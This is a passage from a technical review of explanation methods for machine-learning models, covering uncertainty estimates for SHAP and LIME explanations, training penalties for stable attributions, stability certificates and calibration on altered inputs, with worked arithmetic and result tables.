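
If the fast and sampled explanations have unrelated errors, with average squared sizes A and M, the best weight on the fast explanation is λ = M/(A + M), and the combined error is AM/(A + M). With A = 0.3 and M = 0.1, λ is 0.25 and the combined error is 0.075, lower than either alone. With A = 0.1 and M = 0.3, λ is 0.75 and the combined error is again 0.075, whereas switching to the sampled explanation would raise the error from 0.1 to 0.3.

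Nobody knows A and M without the exact explanations, so the method estimates λ from the calibration set. It groups cases with similar uncertainty, computes a second independent sampled explanation for each, and calculates

λ = Σ (sampled − second)·(sampled − fast) / Σ ‖fast − sampled‖².

With unbiased sampling and independent errors, the numerator averages M and the denominator A + M, which gives the same weight as before.

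### How much recomputing helps

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the method on two tabular datasets (Adult income and the popularity of news articles) and two text datasets (Yelp reviews and Toxigen, which covers toxic language). They used small neural networks for the tabular data and versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa for the text. They took 4,000 cases from each dataset and measured an explanation's error as its distance from a SHAP explanation computed with far more samples. Computing these reference explanations for the Yelp reviews took 20 hours on one A100 processor, or about 18 seconds each.

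Both uncertainty measures detected inaccurate explanations, but not equally well in every case. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the fast explanation's actual error.

| Dataset | Deep uncertainty | Learned uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| News popularity | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Toxigen | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The cheaper measure did better on three datasets. On the texts, it selected cases almost as well as a perfect ranking would have.

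Combining the fast and sampled explanations mattered most on the news and Toxigen data, where the sampled explanations had larger errors than the fast ones. Switching to the sampled explanations there made the results worse, while combining the two reduced the error. Combining also worked better than switching on the other two datasets.

Recomputing 20% of the Yelp explanations reduced the squared error among the worst 5% by about 30%, and the reduction was larger on the tabular data. For the worst 5% of Yelp reviews by rank correlation, the fast explanations tended to rank words in the opposite order to the reference. Recomputing half of all explanations made that correlation positive. In one pizza review that the model classed as negative, the fast explanation missed the words "not amazing", but the combined explanation included them.

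Recomputing 20% of the Yelp explanations raised the mean rank correlation with the reference only from 0.2 to just over 0.3. Since the other 80% did not change, the recomputed ones must have improved by more than 0.5 on average. But with a mean this low, most users would still see a ranking of words that has little in common with the reference. The method's threshold picks out the explanations that are worst compared with the others, so the rest may still be inaccurate.

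The method also requires sampling before it can be used. In these experiments, training used one sampled explanation for each of 2,000 cases, and calibration used two for each of another 1,000, for a total of 4,000. Recomputing 20% of cases avoids 80% of the sampling, so the method must explain about 5,000 cases to save as much sampling as it required, even without counting the computation needed to train the networks. A bank that explains a few hundred decisions a year would do better to sample every time.

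Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test image classifiers or models that generate text. Later work has improved individual parts of their method. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) fits a model such as XGBoost to the sampled outputs, computes that model's Shapley values, and uses sampling to correct for the difference between the fitted model and the original. Its error can be 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. A sampled estimate this much more accurate would deserve more weight in the combination and make recomputing worthwhile in more cases.

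*FADO* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of single scores instead of whole explanations. Its trained explainer repeats each estimate on 100 random resamples of the data, and the spread of the results had a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.90 with the actual error. Dropping the most uncertain scores sharply reduced the average error of the rest, while dropping random ones did not. However, the resulting intervals were not calibrated. If no better explanation is available, a system can reject the doubtful one. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) describes a trained rejector that accepted about 10% fewer low-quality explanations than the best competing method.

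### What more samples cannot fix

A linear formula can describe a model poorly even when the interval is narrow, because a narrow interval only means that more sampling would hardly change the scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise. If all altered copies count equally, the best linear formula is a constant 0.5, with a score of zero for both features. This formula is wrong by 0.5 for every copy, so s² is 0.25 however many copies the explainer uses.

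| Copies | Typical 95% interval for each score | Gap between formula and model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 ± 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.02 | 0.5 |

With 10,000 copies, the explanation gives each feature a precise importance estimate close to zero. Yet when both features are present, removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. SHAP has the same problem. A feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so its exact Shapley value is zero.

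BayesLIME can detect a poor fit because it estimates the size of the error term ε as well as the scores. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited copies the intervals shrink to zero width, while the error term converges to the formula's remaining misfit. A system that stops sampling once the intervals are narrow should therefore also check the size of ε. If it is large, the explainer needs a smaller neighbourhood around the input or a form of explanation that can express interactions, such as Tilia's trees.

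Some evidence supports using the error term. Slack and colleagues used different numbers of copies to generate several explanations for each of 15 handwritten digits, then used the error term to choose one per digit. They hid the parts of the image that the chosen explanation ranked highest and asked 31 people to name the digit. People got 30.7% wrong, compared with 25.7% for explanations chosen using LIME's usual measure of fit, which suggests that explanations chosen using the error term identified parts that were slightly more informative.

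EAGLE cannot concentrate its copies on places where the model departs from the linear formula, because it chooses them by which features they contain and how close they are to the original, without using the model's outputs. Its accuracy guarantee also assumes that the outputs follow this formula plus random noise. Selective Explanations has a similar limit, because it can only approach the SHAP explanation it uses as a reference.

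In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) change the formula instead of the sampling. They found that LIME's formula systematically fails to reproduce the model's output for the input it explains. In the two-feature example, it gives 0.5 where the model gives 0. They require the formula to match that output exactly while using only a few features. They then measure how far the model's outputs differ from the original prediction on altered inputs to which the formula assigns the same value as the original input. Their explanations consistently did better than LIME's on this measure, although LIME sometimes fitted the surrounding altered inputs better.

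Requiring the formula to reproduce the prediction changes the two-feature explanation. If −1 stands for an absent feature and for an output of 0, the best such formula gives both features a score of −0.5. This formula fits the other copies worse than a constant does, but it no longer implies that the two features are irrelevant.

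## Training models for stable explanations

Better sampling makes an explanation more accurate, but it does not change the model. If changing a few pixels changes the basis for the model's decision, an accurate explanation has to change too. Developers who want stable explanations from such a model have to train it differently.

### Penalizing changes in attribution

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adds the stability of explanations to the training loss, to defend against an attack that changes an image invisibly and alters the explanation but not the prediction. On one photograph of a windflower, only 0.1% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 after the attack.

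Their penalty uses integrated gradients, an attribution method that moves in small steps from one input to another and adds up each feature's effect along the way. For a move from x to x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ (x + t(x′ − x)) dt,

where ℓ is the model's loss. The scores add up to the change in the loss, ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). Training minimizes the average over all examples of

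ℓ(x) + λ max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁,

where the maximum covers every x′ within a small distance ε of x, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. For each image, the program searches for the nearby image with the largest penalty, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss and the penalty together.

With λ = 1 and a plain sum in place of the sum of absolute values, the objective becomes ℓ(x) + max [ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)], which equals max ℓ(x′). This is adversarial training, a common defence against manipulated inputs in which the model trains on the most damaging small change to each example. It controls attributions only weakly because positive and negative ones can cancel in the plain sum. If a change raises the loss by 0.5 through one pixel and lowers it by 0.5 through another, the plain sum is 0, while the sum of absolute values is 1.

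The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and training that combines the adversarial loss with the new penalty. Overlap is the share of the most important pixels that stayed the same under attack, measured on correctly classified images.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, with penalty | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, adversarial | Overlap, with penalty |
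|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 47% | 63% | 72% |
| Clothing | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 39% | 46% | 72% |
| Traffic signs | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 54% | 69% | 74% |
| Flowers | 86.8% | 83.8% | 82.4% | 8% | 56% | 66% |

On clothing, the error rate rose from 9.1% to 14.6%, although Chen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as very small. Most of that increase came from the adversarial part, and the penalty improved the overlap with little further increase in error. The flower accuracies are all multiples of 1/136, which suggests a test set of only 136 images, so the differences there are only a few images.

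### What the penalty can remove

A model that gives every input the same output has perfectly stable attributions, all of them zero. These attributions are also faithful, because no feature influences the output, so only measuring the model's accuracy would show that it is useless.

The training objective does not rule this model out. When training on the digits stopped, Chen and colleagues typically saw a loss of about 1 and a penalty term of 10 to 20, which they attribute to ineffective optimization. A model that gave each of the ten digits a probability of 10% would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no penalty. On these figures, it would score better on the objective than the trained network for any λ above about 0.13. Improving the optimizer without reducing λ could therefore produce a worse model.

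A one-layer model shows more exactly what the penalty discards. With labels y of +1 and −1, weights w and an increasing convex function g, Chen and colleagues prove that the penalized loss with λ = 1 is

g(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁).

Suppose a feature averages m in one class and −m in the other, with noise unrelated to the other features. Each unit of weight on it adds m on average to the margin by which the model classifies a case correctly, while the penalty subtracts ε. With ε = 0.1, each unit of weight on a feature with m = 0.5 gives a net gain of 0.4. For a feature with m = 0.05, it gives a net loss of 0.05, so training sets the weight to zero, even if the feature has no noise and therefore separates the classes perfectly.

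Whether that is an improvement depends on how accurate the readings are. If the instrument can be off by 0.1, a difference of 0.05 is unreliable, and removing the feature improves the model. If the instrument is accurate to 0.001, the penalty has removed excellent evidence. The formula treats both cases alike because it doesn't include measurement error. *Show or Suppress?* instead penalizes uncertain measurements with a separate strength for each feature.

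### Steadier maps from less accurate models

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trace instability to curvature, which is how quickly the model's slope changes. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), the gradient attribution is H′(w·x)w, and a change in the input from x to x′ alters it by at most

max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖.

If H is a straight line, H″ is zero and every input gets the same attributions. These attributions are also faithful, but a straight line may be too simple for the task.

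Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The instability figures in the table are for plain gradients and measure how much an explanation changes relative to the model's output, so lower is better.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
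| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Instability, clothing | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps more stable when random noise was added to the image, and blurring helped further. But the maps became less stable relative to changes in the model's output, and blurring only partly reversed this. This measure may exaggerate the instability because it divides by the change in output, which adversarial training is designed to keep small. Faithfulness changed little overall. With blurring, it rose from 0.13 to 0.19 for plain gradients on ImageNette and fell from 0.32 to 0.28 for integrated gradients on clothing images.

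The loss of accuracy is much larger. On ImageNette, a set of images of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, blurring raised the error rate from 3.7% to 33.4%. The stability and faithfulness scores do not reflect this drop in accuracy because they cover only images that all three networks classified correctly.

People did not notice the loss either. Sixty-five graduate students rated maps for clothing and CIFAR-10 images without knowing which network had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average agreement with "I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 for the adversarial ones and 3.14 with blurring. The two networks they trusted more make about twice as many errors on ordinary images as the ordinary networks. They resist manipulated images much better, but the students could not see that in a map.

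Adversarial training and explicit curvature penalties also need a lot of computation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proposes using the learning rate instead. Larger steps during training tend to produce flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights have less effect. The paper links these flatter solutions to more robust gradient attributions.

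### Training the model to use the same evidence

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, object that two matching maps do not prove that a model used the same evidence both times, especially if the maps come from gradient-based methods of limited faithfulness. Their penalty directly tests which parts of an image support the prediction.

The method divides an image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the region that most improves a score for how well the selection supports the prediction. It stops when the chosen regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. It then flips or otherwise transforms the image. A penalty applies at each step unless the corresponding region beats the others by a set margin, and a second penalty applies unless the final selection again reaches 0.7.

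An uncertainty estimate determines where these penalties apply. They apply only if the model classifies the original image correctly, its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the chosen regions are compact. Without these conditions, training could reinforce the model's reliance on the evidence behind a wrong or doubtful answer.

The table gives results for a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes. GC and CGC are earlier penalties that compare gradient-based maps. Stability is the overlap between the explanations of an image and its mirror image. Higher insertion and lower deletion scores are better.

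| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| GC | 91.9% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| CGC | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The older penalties reduced accuracy without making these explanations more stable. The new method nearly doubled stability and reduced accuracy by 0.3 points, but its lead comes partly from its design. The second penalty trains the model to be confident from a few regions, which directly raises the insertion score. The stability measure also penalizes large explanations, and in tests on the full ImageNet the method shrank them from 55% of the image to 31%.

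A different attribution method, Grad-ECLIP, gives a more independent check. On the same type of network, the share of images where it put the most important point on the object barely changed, from 86.6% to 86.4%. On a larger network, the share rose from 49% to 56%, about as much as with CGC.

If training makes a model rely on the same evidence after an image is transformed, the model should also classify transformed images better. Jiao and colleagues found small gains. For one convolutional network, average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose by 0.55 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.12. For another, average accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.33 points, although it fell slightly on cropped and rotated images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.30.

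This penalty also assumes that the transformation leaves the right answer unchanged. Mirroring an image of a motorcycle keeps its label correct, but rotating a 6 can turn it into a 9. A model that learned to use corresponding evidence for both digits could no longer tell them apart.

### Certificates of stability

Stability tests cover only the changes that researchers try. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that no finite random sample can cover every direction in which an image could change, so it also searches for the most disruptive changes. Its method changes the attribution formula without changing the model. Under these adversarial changes, its explanations on ImageNet were on average about 90 times as stable as those of the next-best method. Like any stability result, this one needs to be reported with a faithfulness score.

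A certificate covers every change up to a certain size. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) provides one for each pixel by treating an explanation as a way of sorting pixels into classes. If the classes are "important" and "unimportant", the program adds random noise to the image many times, explains each noisy copy and gives each pixel its most frequent label. With noise of standard deviation σ and a label that appears with probability p, the standard theory guarantees the same label for every image within a distance of

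R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

That distance combines the changes to all pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If all of them change equally, a distance of 0.64 allows each to change by about 0.0016 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half a brightness step in an ordinary image file. The certificate applies to the explanation built from noisy copies, which may differ from the explanation of the original image.

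Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, point out that earlier certificates needed heavily smoothed classifiers and often guaranteed very little. They propose soft stability, a probabilistic guarantee that works with any attribution method, and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. A probabilistic guarantee still permits exceptions. If an explanation survives 300 random changes, the confidence bound used earlier for error rates puts the share of such changes that would disrupt it below about 1%, but an attacker needs only one disruptive change.

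### Weighting human marks by their uncertainty

Developers can also train a model to produce explanations that match human judgement. For medical scans, this means penalizing the difference between the model's heat map and the area that a doctor marked. Doctors usually mark only some of the two-dimensional slices in a three-dimensional scan, so a program has to fill in the rest. *DUE* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how uncertain each filled-in mark is and gives the more uncertain marks less influence.

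A generative model reconstructs the missing slices several times, and the variance of the results at each point serves as the uncertainty estimate. Since this is slow, a second network learns to predict the variance directly. The program converts high variance into a low weight and multiplies the filled-in marks by these weights. Training then minimizes

prediction loss + λ × distance(heat map, weight × mark).

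The weight in this formula changes the target rather than the strength of the penalty. Suppose a point has a mark of 1 and a weight of 0.2, and the model's heat map gives it a value of 0.9. The weight lowers the target from 1 to 0.2, so with squared distances the penalty is (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49. Multiplying the penalty by the weight would instead give 0.2 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.002. The published formula therefore pushes the model toward low heat-map values at points whose marks are doubtful, although doubt about a mark is not evidence that the point is unimportant.

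Zhao and colleagues trained models on only 20 scans or image blocks to simulate a shortage of marked examples. The ROC area in the table is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Overlap measures how closely the model's heat map matches the human marks. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Training | Pancreatic tumours, ROC area | Pancreatic tumours, overlap | Lung nodules, ROC area | Lung nodules, overlap |
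|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 96.8 | 38.8 | 97.6 | 14.3 |
| With the original marks | 96.5 | 36.9 | 96.6 | 31.5 |
| DUE | 99.6 | 51.2 | 98.6 | 33.3 |

DUE gave the best results in all four columns, while training on the original marks alone made predictions slightly worse. However, DUE adds both the filled-in marks and the weights, and no experiment tested the filled-in marks without the weights. The results therefore do not show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

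Another weakness of the pancreas result is that the scans with tumours came from one public dataset and those without from another, so a model could do well by recognizing differences between the datasets. The lung data avoid this problem because the negative examples came from the areas around the nodules. On the lung data, DUE improved overlap by less than two points over the original marks, covering more of each nodule but also including more tissue outside it.

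Overlap with a doctor's marks also does not show that a heat map is faithful. Zhao and colleagues made their heat maps with Grad-CAM, one of the gradient-based methods that Jiao and colleagues consider not faithful enough. Training can move such a map onto the tumour without making the prediction depend on the tumour to the same extent.

DUE uses uncertainty about the human marks, not about the model's predictions. It can therefore give a mark a low weight on a scan where the model's prediction has low uncertainty, and a high weight on one where the prediction has high uncertainty. Löfström and colleagues cite DUE as an example of using uncertainty to train or constrain explanations, but incorrectly describe the uncertainty as predictive.

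### An ultrasound classifier with prototypes for doubt

*ProtoASNet* (Vaseli, Gu and colleagues, 2023) builds the explanation and the uncertainty estimate into the classifier. The network grades aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from ultrasound videos. It compares each video with learned prototypes, short patterns taken from training videos, and bases its prediction on the similarities. A doctor can view the matching clips.

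Each of the three grades (none, early and significant) has ten prototypes. Ten more represent ambiguous or uninformative videos, and similarity to these produces an uncertainty estimate α between 0 and 1. During training, α lets the network replace part of its prediction with the correct answer, at a price. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct grade, this part of the loss is

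−ln[(1 − α)p + α] − λ ln(1 − α).

With λ = 0.3, the value Vaseli and colleagues chose, a video with p = 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 at α = 0 and 0.72 at α = 0.5. For a video with p = 0.9, the same change raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.26. If α could be set freely for each video, raising it above zero would lower the loss only when p is below 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.77. In practice, the network has to predict α from the video, so it learns to recognize the kinds of videos it tends to get wrong.

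Vaseli and colleagues call this estimate aleatoric, and its prototypes mostly came from poor-quality videos. But the formula rewards a high α wherever the network performs badly, whether because the image is blurred or because the training data lacks similar cases.

They trained and tested the network on 2,572 heart examinations from one hospital. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three grades, was 80.0% per examination, compared with 78.3% for the best model without built-in explanations. On single videos, that model did slightly better, with 76.0% compared with 75.4%. On TMED-2, a public dataset of still images, the method reached 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for an earlier model. The system discarded highly uncertain images before combining the rest into one diagnosis, so a patient could still get a diagnosis when some images were unclear.

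Removing the uncertainty prototypes and their loss term shows what they add, at least on the validation videos:

| | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| Errors ranked as more uncertain than correct answers | 73% | 75% |
| Prototypes needed per explanation (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Variety of prototypes between cases (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

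The first row suggests that uncertainty prototypes keep the other prototypes from fitting poor videos. Error detection improved slightly, and the explanations became shorter but less varied. Vaseli and colleagues show that the prototypes often highlight thickened valve flaps, a recognized sign of the disease. They also describe a case that the network flagged as uncertain because the flaps were barely visible. They did not test whether the explanations help doctors or stay the same when a video changes slightly.

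A later prototype network, *PINet* (2026), is explicitly trained for stability. During training, it contrasts real images with empty inputs and a rough indication of where the object should be, to learn what an uncertain representation looks like. Its accuracy and its ability to locate objects held up under noise on standard bird and car photo datasets.

### Calibrating the model on altered inputs

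LIME, SHAP and similar methods rely on the model's outputs for inputs with parts missing. These inputs look unlike anything in the training data, and Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that models are often badly miscalibrated on them. Correcting the miscalibration does not require retraining the model.

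They define the importance of a set of features S as the reduction in the model's average loss when it sees S, compared with seeing nothing. For the usual classification loss, they show that

importance(S) = baseline bias + information in the output about the class − calibration error.

The baseline bias measures how far the model's output without any features is from the actual class frequencies.

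A useful feature can therefore look harmful. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the model outputs 50% when given no features, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Given one feature, it picks the right class 80% of the time. If it outputs 80% confidence, its loss is 0.50 and the feature's importance is 0.19. If it outputs 99%, its loss is 0.93 and the importance is −0.24, although the feature contains the same information.

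For explanations of single predictions, Decker and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared distance between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ)).

At δ = 0.05, the bound's second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their average squared distance cannot exceed 4. The bound is true but uninformative for them, so the case for correcting single explanations depends on the experiments.

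The correction, ReCalX, is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each level of alteration. For example, one temperature might apply when up to 10% of the features are missing and another when 10% to 20% are. The researchers fitted each temperature to 2,000 altered copies of 200 held-out cases. The scaling doesn't change which class the model predicts for an input. The table gives the largest calibration error at any level, for image models with regions blacked out and for a network on tabular data with features set to their averages.

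| Model and data | Original | One temperature from intact inputs | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Simple network, electricity prices | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| Simple network, credit | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |

Ordinary temperature scaling made three of these four models worse on altered inputs. A developer who calibrates a model only on unaltered inputs can therefore damage its explanations.

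ReCalX also made explanations more stable. It reduced the average change in explanations under small input changes by 3% to 23% in all 24 combinations of four image models, three explanation methods and two ways of hiding image regions. ReCalX did not make the models simpler or less accurate, so some of the instability came from unreliable outputs on images with hidden regions, not from how the models used the original images.

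To test whether the importance scores were also better, Decker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features and retrained the models. On the electricity data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the corrected ranking and 24% with the original one. Because they retrained the models, this result shows that the corrected ranking is better at finding features that contain information about the outcome, but it is weaker evidence about what the original model relied on.

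A single temperature per level also corrects only the average error at that level. If a network is too confident about half-hidden dogs and not confident enough about half-hidden birds, no single temperature can correct both, and the explanations for at least one of them will still be based on misleading probabilities.
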